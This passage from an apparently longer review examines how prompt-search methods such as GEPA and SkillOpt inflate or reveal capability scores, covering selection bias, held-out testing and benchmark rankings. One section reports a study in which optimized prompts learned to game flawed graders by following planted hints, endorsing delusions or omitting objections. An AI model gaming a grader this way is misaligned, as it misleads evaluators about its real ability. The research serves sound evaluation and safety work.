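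Giummarra and colleagues also used the task-by-task differences from each search to simulate the case of no true improvement. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for four searches on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems. SkillOpt is a related method that edits a "skill", a page of advice placed before the task, and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set, used as the validation set.

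| Search | Candidates and tasks | Formula | Simulated median | Simulated 95th percentile | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 on 100 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 on 100 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 on 100 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 on 50 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

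Two of the searches, GEPA and SkillOpt, each gained 6.0 points on validation. GEPA had tested 3 candidates on 100 problems. Its gain was larger than luck would plausibly produce, and most of it carried over to new problems. SkillOpt had tested 20 candidates on 50 problems, where luck alone would produce a gain of about that size, and almost all of its gain disappeared on new problems. Four cases are too few to turn the simulation into a pass/fail test for prompts, and Giummarra and colleagues don't propose using it as one.

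Resampling the test items can estimate the false gain without assuming that the prompts' scores are independent. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments. They resampled the test comments 4,000 times, subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gain, and recorded the largest difference in each resample. Each resample used the same comments for every prompt, so the calculation preserves the similarity between prompts. The best prompt had gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 that chance alone would produce.

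Part of that noise came from measuring accuracy on whichever group of comments the model handled worst. On all three benchmarks, chance raised this measure about three times as much as it raised accuracy on the whole test. An evaluator who searched for the best prompt and then reported only the most alarming category of tasks would probably have a similar problem.

The formula also leaves out harmful revisions. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of revisions after the first improved on the prompt they replaced. Suppose a revision lowers the true success rate by 3 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 points. The search accepts the revision only if the error raises the score by more than 3 points. When that happens, the error adds 4.6 points on average, so the search records a gain of 1.6 points for a prompt that is 3 points worse.

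### Reusing the validation tasks

Standard statistical corrections can account for picking the best of several candidates if the analyst fixes them all in advance. A prompt search, however, uses the scores of earlier candidates to write each new one. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies this kind of analysis, in which each look at the data can influence what the analyst tries next. It cites Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst selects the variables that seem to predict an outcome, fits a model to the same data, and finds apparently significant relationships even when none of the variables is related to the outcome.

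Their remedy is a reusable holdout, a test set that the analyst can consult only through a program. In the version called Thresholdout, the analyst explores a training set freely and submits each result to the program, which compares its average on the training set with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, the program reports only that. If they differ, it returns the holdout average with random noise added. This reveals so little about the holdout that the number of checks the program can answer grows exponentially with the holdout's size, as long as not too many of the results are overfitted.

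GEPA, by contrast, uses the exact score on every validation task to pick parents and to choose the winner. Giummarra and colleagues cite the reusable holdout but rely on a simpler safeguard, separate test tasks that are withheld from the optimizers. This works as long as nobody acts on the result. If an evaluator sees a disappointing test score, revises the prompt and tests again, the test set has become another validation set.

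Hu and Tang measured how far validation scores differ from true accuracy. In their main study, which they planned in advance, small Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. The final validation score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection tasks, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

They found the same problem in GEPA, using the newer model Qwen3.5-4B. With 16 validation tasks and a budget of 1,000 calls, GEPA's validation score showed a gain of 38.8 points at sorting questions by type, but the held-out gain was 19.2. At classifying bank customers' queries, the validation gain was 18.8 points and the held-out gain was 1.2. On school mathematics, the validation score showed a gain of 6.2 points for a prompt that was 0.9 points worse on held-out tasks. With 256 validation tasks, the validation and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points.

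The search overstated improvement just as badly when it started from a strong prompt, as it would for an evaluator who already has one. When GEPA started from the best prompt of an earlier run and used 16 validation tasks, the reported improvement was 25.0 points on both the question-sorting and banking benchmarks. The held-out improvement was 1.6 points on question sorting and 4.1 points on banking.

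However, small validation sets did not clearly make GEPA's search itself worse. On question sorting, with a budget of 2,250 calls, it gained 18.5, 20.4 and 19.0 held-out points with 16, 64 and 256 validation tasks. The small sets held up because each validation used fewer calls, which left more of the budget for new prompts. An evaluator might therefore search on a small set and save the remaining tasks for the final measurement. MIPROv2, the optimizer that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, did do worse with a small set. On the same benchmark, it gained only 5.8 points with 16 validation tasks, compared with 11.4 with 256.

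A modest number of fresh tasks removes the bias but leaves a large margin of error. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, the estimated gain was right on average, but individual estimates were off by about 6 points. Estimates based on the selection scores were off by 15.5 points. Measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish which prompt looked best from how well a search procedure does, on average, on new tasks. Their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of prompts when the search ends, then repeatedly splits a new pool of tasks in two. For each split, it gives every prompt a weight based on its score on one part, then calculates the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other part.

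In the main SIREN experiments, the weights are nearly equal. Two prompts that scored 60% and 50% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The result is therefore close to the shortlist's average, which cannot exceed the true success rate of its best prompt. That makes SIREN a cautious basis for a lower bound on capability. An evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do with the winning prompt can test that prompt directly on the fresh tasks.

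### GEPA and SkillOpt on two models

The main experiment by Giummarra and colleagues is more informative about hand-written prompts than most studies of search because it includes a manual prompt as well as a minimal one. They compared four conditions: a one-line prompt, the prompt GEPA evolved from it, the one-line prompt with a skill from SkillOpt, and a short manual prompt written according to standard practice. They tested all four on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, using the same 500 held-out HotpotQA questions and 250 held-out MATH-500 problems. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the revisions.

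The MATH-500 scores in the table are percentages of correct answers. The HotpotQA scores use F1, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the reference answer.

| Benchmark and model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Manual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
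| HotpotQA, Qwen | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |

On MATH-500, GEPA raised the score from 0.852 to 0.908 for DeepSeek and from 0.828 to 0.904 for Qwen. Both gains remain statistically significant after a correction for the study's eight main comparisons. GEPA's lead over the manual prompt was smaller, 3.6 points for each model. The person who wrote the manual prompt did not revise it after seeing the model's failures, and doing so might have reduced that lead.

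On HotpotQA, GEPA returned the one-line prompt unchanged for Qwen, and its new prompt for DeepSeek made no significant difference. The manual prompt lowered both models' scores by more than two points. In an earlier pilot, GEPA started from a carefully tuned prompt, ran for nearly ten hours, and returned the same prompt. The main study therefore started from a single line to leave the optimizers more room for improvement.

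SkillOpt raised its selection score, measured on validation questions, but lowered the score on held-out questions. With DeepSeek, it accepted one edit that raised the selection score by 0.8 points, and the held-out score dropped by 6.2 points. The edit added an instruction to include attached phrases, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the reference answer was just the number. With Qwen, the selection score rose from 62.0 to 77.6, while the held-out score dropped by 3.2 points.

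A gain of 15.6 points seems too large for luck alone. Qwen's starting score on the selection set was also 20 points below the one-line prompt's score on the test set, though both sets had the same kind of task. The edited skill includes an instruction never to return an empty response, so SkillOpt may have fixed failures that were common during the search and rare during the final test. If so, a larger selection set would not have helped.

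Giummarra and colleagues distinguish gains from better reasoning, from better-formed answers, and from requests that complete instead of failing. To see which kind GEPA had produced for DeepSeek, they checked every MATH-500 problem on which the result changed. The evolved prompt turned 18 wrong results into right ones and 4 right results into wrong ones. In 12 of the 18, the model had previously used all 4,096 allowed tokens without giving a visible answer. In the other 6, its answer had been mathematically correct but in a form the scorer rejected, such as 106 instead of 106 degrees. They found no case in which the new prompt corrected a demonstrable mathematical error.

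Such gains are still useful to an evaluator, because the model could already solve those six problems and the first score understated its ability. But a scorer that accepted equivalent answers would have marked those six correct without any search, and a larger token allowance might have been enough for many of the other twelve.

Qwen's gain may be more substantial. With the evolved prompt, it solved 22 problems that it had missed with the one-line prompt, and missed 3 that it had solved. Each condition had one timeout, so failed requests do not explain the difference. Giummarra and colleagues describe it as a gain in correctness, without claiming that the model's hidden reasoning improved. However, they count a request as completed whenever the server responds, and this included DeepSeek's 12 missing answers, so some of Qwen's gain may also come from answers that no longer ran out of tokens.

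Headroom here means the difference between the baseline score and the best score that any change of text could achieve with the same weights, settings and scorer. Nobody can observe that best score, so a better prompt gives only a lower bound on the headroom. GEPA's result for DeepSeek implies headroom of at least 5.6 points over the one-line prompt, subject to sampling error, and further search might find more. The lack of improvement on HotpotQA does not prove that the headroom there is zero.

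The held-out scores also give lower bounds on the models' ability. With GEPA's prompt, DeepSeek solves at least 87% of such mathematics problems and Qwen at least 86%, if we take the bottom of each 95% confidence interval as the bound.

Each search ran once per model and benchmark, so the study can't show how much the outcome depends on luck in the search itself. An earlier run on Qwen, in which many more requests failed, produced a different mathematics prompt and a gain of 4.8 points instead of 7.6.

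### Knowledge that the prompt supplies

Even a properly measured score can mislead if the prompt contains knowledge that the model lacks. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) evolved prompts for graduate-level science questions and for algebra proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The prompts at first told the model what to do, then gradually began coaching it on how to do it. Later algebra prompts recommended Eisenstein's criterion, a test for polynomials that cannot be factored, and warned against common Lean formatting errors. Later science prompts gave advice on counting loops in quantum field theory. The final prompts were about twice as long as the first.

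With DeepSeek-V3.2, the evolved prompt scored 100.0% on algebra and 94.4% on science, against 97.2% and 91.7% for a detailed hand-written prompt. The published scores are all multiples of 1/36, so each test probably had 36 questions, with the evolved prompt getting one more right on each. A one-question difference is too small to establish that the evolved prompt was better. The change in the prompts' content is more informative than the scores.

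DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out the whole optimization, so much of the advice presumably came from its own knowledge and the feedback from failed proofs. An evaluator could reasonably count that as bringing out an ability the model already had. That is harder to claim when a stronger model writes the prompt. In the study by Giummarra and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote Qwen's winning mathematics prompt, which contains formulas for circles, polygons, reflections and triangle centres, some with worked examples. Qwen may well have known all of them. Without a test of the prompt with the formulas removed, it is unclear how much of the 90.4% depends on them.

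This may not matter if an attacker could easily get the same prompt, perhaps from the same stronger model, because the evaluator then needs to know how well the model and prompt perform together. But if the prompt contains expertise the attacker would lack, the score overstates what the model contributes.

Sometimes the added knowledge is useless. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to improve an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 revised the prompt. Nearly half the words in the winning prompt were training questions copied out with their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by 0.202 on the 24 validation tasks, but by only 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks about other topics.

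The answer key did not cause that gap. When Lumer and colleagues ran the winning prompt on the 24 training questions, the score rose by only 0.090, about as much as on unfamiliar topics. They attribute the gap to selection on a small validation set with noisy graders. But the agent could already look up the facts and got 92% of the training questions right with the original prompt, so an answer key could well make more difference in a test that the model has to pass from memory.

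They also tested a version of the winning prompt without the answer key, which left a set of simple rules, such as supporting each claim with its own citation. This version kept 0.047 of a 0.083 gain on 100 held-out tasks, and the difference between the two versions was within the margin of error. Lumer and colleagues infer that a person who wrote these rules would capture most of the gain. But GEPA had found the rules first, so the result doesn't show that a person would have thought of them unaided.

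### Prompts that exploit the grader

A search keeps whatever raises the score, including tricks that fool the grader. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, ran GEPA with three deliberately flawed graders. In one setting, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint at a wrong answer, and the grader rewarded the model for following the hint. Another grader rewarded agreement with delusional ideas, but only when the user had a history of trusting AI uncritically. In the last setting, the model had to build a chain of words linked by common phrases and list every possible objection to each link. The grader, another language model, read those objections, so the model could score higher by listing none.

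In all three settings, optimization generally raised the grader's score and lowered a separate score for what the researchers actually wanted. The word-chain setting is the closest to a capability test. If a language model grades written plans for a dangerous task, a search could find a prompt that makes the plans sound more confident without improving them. The score would rise, and the evaluator might overestimate the model's capability. An automatic verifier is harder to fool, but it can still be fooled. In the practice-server example, a model might find the secret string in a file that somebody left readable by mistake.

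Biddulph and Carroll see an advantage in this because evolved prompts are in plain language that people can inspect. A strategy for exploiting a grader is hidden in the weights when a model learns it through further training, but it usually has to be written in the prompt when GEPA finds it. In their experiments, prompts that led to frequent exploitation usually described it, and did so more consistently than the written reasoning of models that had learned the same exploits through reinforcement learning. After a language model deleted the offending instructions, exploitation dropped and the intended score rose. An evaluator could similarly read the winning prompt, remove anything that targets the grader or gives away answers, and run the held-out test with what remains.

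However, inspection has limits. In most of the GEPA runs, Biddulph and Carroll asked the optimizing model to look for exploits, because otherwise it seemed reluctant to suggest them. They report that even without that request, prompts were easier to monitor than written reasoning. They tested only one solver model, the fairly small Qwen3-30B-A3B, and only tricks simple enough to need no step-by-step reasoning.

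A few prompts also worked indirectly. One made the model copy the planted answer more often just by telling it that it was a logic engine interacting with a grading script. If a model already exploits the grader under the seed prompt, selection does not favor adding an instruction about it, so the evaluator will find nothing suspicious in the prompt.

Knowledge that a prompt supplies can be even harder to spot than an exploit. Telling whether a technical hint in a biology or hacking prompt is general advice or the one step the model could not have worked out takes a specialist, whereas anyone can see that an instruction never to admit a weakness is aimed at the grader.

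### Conditions for a lower bound

To show that a model can do one particular task, an evaluator needs a verified success under a prompt that does not give away the solution. Trying many prompts first doesn't weaken this evidence, so the evaluator doesn't need a held-out set.

A claim about a success rate needs evidence from tasks that the search did not use. Hu and Tang recommend reporting a held-out score with its standard error alongside the score that the search used for selection. Giummarra and colleagues also want researchers to report failed requests and badly formed answers separately, since both can be mistaken for a lack of ability.

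Lumer and colleagues add that the held-out tasks should cover different topics from the search tasks, and that searches should be repeated. Their three runs improved the held-out score by 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112, while the gap between validation and held-out gains ranged from 0.034 to 0.160. An evaluator therefore can't measure the inflation in one search and subtract it from the result of another.

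An evaluator needs repeated searches to support a claim about the search method, but one search can establish a lower bound on what the model can do. If the model does well on fresh tasks with a prompt from a single search, it can do at least that well, even if nine other searches would have failed. But an evaluator who runs several searches and reports the best held-out result has to correct again for having selected the highest score.

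The bound also applies only to the model tested. Marchenko and Somov took four prompts that had significantly improved one model's accuracy on its weakest group and ran them on two other models. None of the gains carried over, and in some cases accuracy fell significantly. Developers could therefore wrongly judge a new model safe because it scores no higher than an older one, when the prompt evolved on the older model and may put the new one at a disadvantage.

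The hardest condition to meet in dangerous-capability evaluations is probably having enough tasks. Estimating a success rate precisely takes a few hundred held-out tasks, which is feasible for short questions but not for simulated attacks that last hours. An evaluator with only 20 long tasks can estimate the model's success rate only within a wide margin, but a single verified success still proves that the model can do that task.

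## Benchmark comparisons: searched prompts against fixed ones

The gain from a prompt search depends as much on the baseline prompt as on the prompt the search finds. Public leaderboards are useful for measuring this gain because they usually test every model with the same fixed prompt, which nobody has tuned to any of them.

### Six models on seven benchmarks

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, made this comparison on HELM, a collection of benchmarks with a public leaderboard. They took their prompts from DSPy, a programming framework that includes several prompt optimizers. Three of the benchmarks were general: MMLU-Pro (hard questions from many subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The other four were medical, and covered calculations from patient notes, errors in clinical texts and two sets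 of exam questions. Each model worked under five kinds of prompt:

- **Fixed:** HELM's standard instruction, which does not ask for any reasoning.
- **Reformatted:** the same instruction in DSPy's template.
- **Step by step:** the same template, with a request to reason before answering.
- **BFRS:** the step-by-step template with up to three worked examples. The program runs the model on training questions, collects answers that score well, and tries 16 random sets of them as examples.
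- **MIPROv2:** new instructions and worked examples together. The program makes 13 trials and uses the results of earlier ones to choose the next combination.

Both optimizers generate candidate prompts, score them on validation questions and keep the best. Neither is strictly evolutionary, because neither breeds new prompts from the ones it keeps. Aali and colleagues kept HELM's test questions out of both searches.

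Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the fixed prompt scored 60.5%, the reformatted prompt 61.4%, the step-by-step prompt 66.2% and the two optimizers 66.3%. Reformatting accounts for 0.9 of the 5.8 points between the fixed prompt and the optimizers, the request to reason step by step for 4.8, and the search for 0.1.

| Model | Fixed | Reformatted | Step by step | BFRS | MIPROv2 | Best minus fixed |
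|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 | +4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 | +4.9 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 | +12.6 |

The spread in the last column, from 2.3 to 12.6 points, mostly reflects how much each model's score depended on being asked to reason. Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, gained 11.2 of its 12.6 points from the step-by-step prompt alone. o3 Mini, the only model in the group trained to reason before answering, gained least, and its best score came from the prompt that was only reformatted. The better optimizer beat the plain step-by-step prompt by 1.4 points on Qwen3 4B and by at most 0.4 on the other five models.

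Aali and colleagues also tested two models on the medical calculations using optimized prompts without the request to reason, leaving the instructions and worked examples unchanged. GPT-4o averaged 19.9% without written reasoning and 26.8% with it. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% without it and 21.7% with it. The optimizers' other changes evidently did little to make up for the missing reasoning.

HELM's fixed prompt made the models look considerably weaker than they were, mostly because it didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, which a person can fix by adding one sentence. The study is therefore good evidence against testing with a careless prompt, but much weaker evidence for automatic search, since an evaluator who already asks for step-by-step reasoning would have gained almost nothing from the search. This may be partly because most of the tasks were multiple-choice or short-answer questions,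 with outputs capped below 200 tokens, and advice about method can help only so much with such questions.

Every search run cost less than $10, but the optimized prompts add about 1,750 to 1,800 tokens to each question, compared with 164 for the step-by-step prompt.

In one case, Llama 3.3 on MMLU-Pro, MIPROv2's prompt scored 56.5%, below both the fixed prompt (64.7%) and the step-by-step prompt (68.5%). The optimizer had only 35 training and 35 validation questions for that benchmark, and Hu and Tang found in their experiments that MIPROv2 does worse with a small validation set.

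### Changes in ranking

The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks when Aali and colleagues gave each model its best prompt. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead. On the medical calculations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet trailed o3 Mini 21.0% to 34.0% with the fixed prompt and led 35.3% to 34.7% with the best prompts. Sometimes the gap grew instead, as on GPQA, where the same two models were 0.6 points apart with the fixed prompt and 4.3 points apart with their best prompts.

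Choosing each model's best prompt after seeing the test scores introduces selection bias. The bias is small for the average gain, which is reported as about 6 points and would have been 5.7 with the step-by-step prompt for every model. It matters more for close rankings. Claude's final lead of 0.6 points on the medical calculations is well within the margin of error, and every search and test ran only once. The loss of o3 Mini's 13-point lead is better supported.

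A changed ranking is a safety problem when a developer clears a new model because it scores lower than one already judged safe. Evaluators can get the order wrong if they take more care over one model's prompt than the other's. Llama 3.3 beat Qwen3 4B by 9.4 points on average when both used the fixed prompt, and by 3.8 points when each used its best prompt. But Qwen with its best prompt outscored Llama with the fixed one, 60.4% to 57.2%.

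All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have surpassed them. Most leading models now reason before they answer, as o3 Mini does, so they no longer need a prompt to get the largest gain in this study.

### GEPA against the step-by-step prompt

Aali and colleagues also ran GEPA on MMLU-Pro to check whether their findings depended on DSPy. The table compares GEPA's results with those of the fixed and step-by-step prompts on the same benchmark.

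| Model | Fixed | Step by step | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 79.7 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.2 | 67.6 | 73.2 |
| o3 Mini | 77.1 | 76.2 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.7 | 68.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.9 | 66.2 | 55.1 |

GEPA beat the fixed prompt on five of the six models and scored 1.3 points lower on Llama 3.3, a difference within the margin of error. It averaged 69.6%, which is 4.4 points above the fixed prompt and 2.6 points below the step-by-step prompt, which required no search. GEPA beat the step-by-step prompt on only two models, by 1.4 points on o3 Mini and 5.6 on GPT-4o. Its GPT-4o score was also 2.1 points above the better DSPy optimizer's, so on that model search did produce gains beyond those from the standard advice.

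Search also raised scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% with the reformatted prompt, 75.3% with step-by-step reasoning, 78.4% with GEPA and 78.8% with MIPROv2. With either optimizer, about a quarter of the total gain came from search.

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, found no benefit from prompt search. They tested the older GPT-4o-mini on six sets of 200 questions. For up to three rounds, their optimizer showed a language model the questions that the current prompt had got wrong, asked it to revise the prompt, and kept the best revisions. The resulting prompts averaged 74.0% to 74.3%, depending on how many examples the optimizer had, compared with 74.5% for the plain prompt. Adding the five most similar solved examples to each question scored up to 78.3%.

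The setup of that search may explain the result. The starting prompts asked for answers without explanation, and the optimizer was told to preserve the output format, so it was unlikely to add step-by-step reasoning, the one change that made a large difference on HELM.

Adding instructions to a prompt does not always help. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analyses the edits several optimizers made across a range of models and benchmarks. Edits that made a prompt more complex tended to go with lower scores on mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts, while edits that encouraged step-by-step work tended to go with higher scores on logical and sequential tasks. These are correlations in prompts the optimizers had already produced, so they don't prove that the edits caused the differences.

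### Prompts that people would not write

A person could have written the most useful change in the HELM study, but Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) found prompts that hardly anyone would write. Their method, described in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, improves a prompt by deleting parts of it, often until it is no longer grammatical.

For example, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, answered 78.7% of arithmetic word problems correctly when given the standard phrase "Let's think step by step". A longer sentence from an earlier study, which asked the model to work the problem out step by step and be sure of the answer, raised the score to 81.5%. When Wang and colleagues deleted several words from that sentence, leaving "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", the score rose to 86.7%.

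A simple greedy method found that prompt by trying to delete one token at a time and keeping the deletions that helped. But greedy runs that deleted tokens in a different order ended with different prompts and noticeably different scores, so some runs were getting stuck on worse prompts. The evolutionary version, PromptQuine, keeps a population of pruned prompts instead. It starts from a prompt made of worked examples and gives every token an on-off switch. Each mutation switches off more tokens without reordering the rest, and the highest-scoring prompts survive to produce the next generation.

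Wang and colleagues tested whether selection helps by comparing PromptQuine with random deletion on two text-classification tasks. Each method could try 1,000 different prompts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. PromptQuine found far more prompts than random deletion that beat the greedy method's average, and its advantage grew as the starting prompt got longer and good deletions became rarer. Across a wider set of tasks, its pruned prompts matched or beat those of standard optimizers.

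Pruning is useful to evaluators because a pruned prompt contains only words from the original, so a gain that holds up on new questions must come from something the model could already do. An evolved prompt that grows longer may supply knowledge the model lacks, as GEPA's sometimes do. However, the evidence for pruning comes mostly from small or old models and short tasks, and current models may be less sensitive to odd wording.

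*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a similar result for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The search was for a short cue, a few tokens placed at the start of the model's response. GEPA, adapted to the same task, wrote explicit instructions to reason, 9 tokens long for one model and 64 for the other. The instructions improved accuracy on competition mathematics, but the short cues scored higher on all three reasoning benchmarks. GEPA had up to 5,000 rollouts and feedback on which answers were correct, whereas the search for cues used no answer labels. GEPA was run only once per model, so part of the difference could be luck.

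A search can also find a new procedure for the model to follow. *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization Discovers Emergent Multimodal Reasoning Strategies in Vision-Language Models* (Bharthulwar, Rho and Brown, 2025) evolved prompts for questions about images, using as few as 20 labelled examples per task. Its method selects prompts by tournament, as Promptbreeder does, but a quarter of each prompt's fitness comes from a language model's rating of its clarity and relevance, which discourages nonsensical prompts.

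Some of the evolved prompts told the model to request operations on the image, such as cropping it into quarters and examining each one. A second language model turned each request into a Python program and ran it. The table gives scores for GPT-4o mini on four of the nine tasks.

| Task | No reasoning request | Step by step | Evolved prompt | Evolved prompt with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about pictures | 49.5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 60.5 |
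| Everyday physics | 42.6 | 43.9 | 47.2 | 61.7 |
| Geometry | 37.8 | 39.1 | 35.2 | 42.1 |
| Counting damaged buildings | 21.5 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 32.1 |

Without Python, the evolved prompts beat the step-by-step prompt on five of the nine tasks and lost on four. With Python, scores rose by an average of 6.5 points across the eight tasks where the prompts called for it. The experiment doesn't include a hand-written prompt with the same access to Python, so it can't separate the value of the evolved wording from that of the tool.

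Bharthulwar and colleagues steered the search toward the tool use they describe as emergent. Their starting prompts already suggested dividing the image into regions and drawing boxes around objects, and they chose mutation instructions that encouraged tool use. The published scores also warrant some caution, because Promptbreeder, their baseline, improved on the plain prompt by exactly 0.1 points on all nine tasks, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

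### Games and the limits of wording

*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi, 2026) tested whether a better prompt could make a weak player strong. The researchers had Qwen3 8B, the small model from GEPA's experiments, play tic-tac-toe and three variants on larger or three-dimensional boards, and rated each player on the Elo scale used in chess.

GEPA produced two prompts that improved the model's rating, but even the better one gave only a modest gain and left the model well below a simple program that looks one move ahead. That program wins immediately if it can, otherwise blocks an immediate loss, and otherwise plays a default move. Any prompt could state its first two rules in a sentence, so the model's weakness is probably in reading the board reliably, which advice does little to fix.

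Sha and colleagues improved the model's play by fine-tuning it on a solver's moves. But that training teaches the model which moves are right, so the improvement doesn't show that the model already had the skill and the prompts had failed to bring it out.

The evolved prompt also made the model far more repetitive. In 200 games against an opponent that follows a simple rule of thumb, the model played 96 different games with the original prompt and 6 with the evolved one. Against a perfect player, it played 2 different games with the evolved prompt.

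This could matter in dangerous-capability evaluations that allow repeated attempts. They often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and varied attempts help raise it. Suppose one prompt gives a model an independent 10% chance of solving each task on every attempt. After 20 attempts, the model will have solved about 88% of the tasks. Suppose another prompt makes the model solve 30% of the tasks every time and the rest never. It does better on a single attempt, 30% to 10%, but after 20 attempts it is still at 30%. A search that ranks prompts by average score would choose the second one. Sha and colleagues did not measure pass@k, so we don't know whether evolved prompts often have this effect.

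*Knowing How to Edit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares five prompt optimizers, including its own, on two small Llama models and GPT-4o. It reports that across all its datasets, the differences between models are substantially larger than the gain from any optimizer. This is clearest in competition mathematics, where the Llama models scored 31% and 36% and GPT-4o scored 81%. The best optimizer raised GPT-4o's score to 86%.

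The paper's results support the claim on only some datasets. On a test of ambiguous pronouns, GPT-4o scored 58%, less than either Llama model, and one optimizer raised its score by 13 points. On medical questions, GPT-4o led by 4 or 5 points, about as much as the best optimizer added to scores.

On the hardest science questions, GPT-4o scored 22%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. In the HELM study, it scored 45.5% on a larger set of questions from the same source, even with the fixed prompt. Something in the test setup was probably lowering GPT-4o's score, and none of the optimizers fixed it, with the best reaching only 24%. When a search ends without improvement, the model may have reached its limit, or the test setup may be hiding its ability.

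### Reasoning models and expert prompts

An evaluator deciding whether to pay for a search today would want to see it compared, on current reasoning models, with a prompt that an expert had worked hard on. Few such comparisons exist. Three studies from 2026 come closest, but none reports giving the person writing the prompt as many attempts as the search had, or the same failures to study.

The most recent comparison, *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026), compared a hand-written prompt with four kinds of optimizer, including GEPA. On the reasoning model qwen3.8-flash, neither the hand-written prompt nor the optimizers made much difference. The plain prompt scored 0.667 on financial analysis, 0.977 on extracting facts from contracts and 0.844 on mathematics. The hand-written prompt came within 0.002 of those scores on all three tasks, and GEPA raised the financial analysis score by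 0.002.

One of the paper's own search methods made scores much worse in several runs on the financial task, where it returned a prompt that scored about 0.13. The method first adjusted the prompt according to a profile of the model's supposed weaknesses, then evolved the result.

These tests were small, with 8 validation tasks, 20 held-out tasks and very short searches, so they could easily have missed a modest gain. A more convincing test used 190 graduate-level science questions. Five kinds of prompt all scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and GEPA ran for 28 iterations without accepting a revision.

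Yang and Li also found no clear gain on very hard questions, which leave more room to improve than a test where scores are already in the high eighties. They selected 90 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists, on which the model was right about 10% of the time. With each of the six kinds of prompt, the model answered two or three of the 30 held-out questions correctly. GEPA added rules about chemical notation and physics to its prompt, but they didn't help. There was no significant difference in a larger round with 100 questions either. Yang and Li conclude that prompts can fix misunderstandings about the task or the format, but can't supply missing knowledge or make up for a token limit that cuts the answer short.

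The same study reports one large gain, on the financial task with gpt-6. GEPA raised the score from 0.70 to 0.84, while the hand-written prompt scored 0.70. Part of the improvement came from rules that GEPA derived from the grader's feedback and added to the prompt. Without them, the score fell to 0.81. Yang and Li attribute the rest to clearer instructions about accounting terms and the order of calculations. This is the best evidence in these studies that search can still beat a hand-written prompt by a wide margin on a recent model, but it comes from one search on one task. Elsewhere, the paper gives the final score as 0.89 without explaining the difference.

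Yang and Li also found that changes to a model service can badly distort such comparisons. When they repeated the science test two days later with an identical prompt, qwen3.8-flash's score fell from 87.3% to 65.0%. They attribute the drop to a temporary change on the provider's side. An evaluator who tested the fixed prompt on the bad day and the evolved prompt on a good one would have reported a gain of 22 points.

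Pandey and colleagues also took the prompts they had evolved on DeepSeek-V3.2 and ran them unchanged on three other models. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 36, which appears to be the size of each test.

| Model and test | Simple hand-written | Careful hand-written | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, algebra | 18 | 17 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, science | 33 | 33 | 33 |
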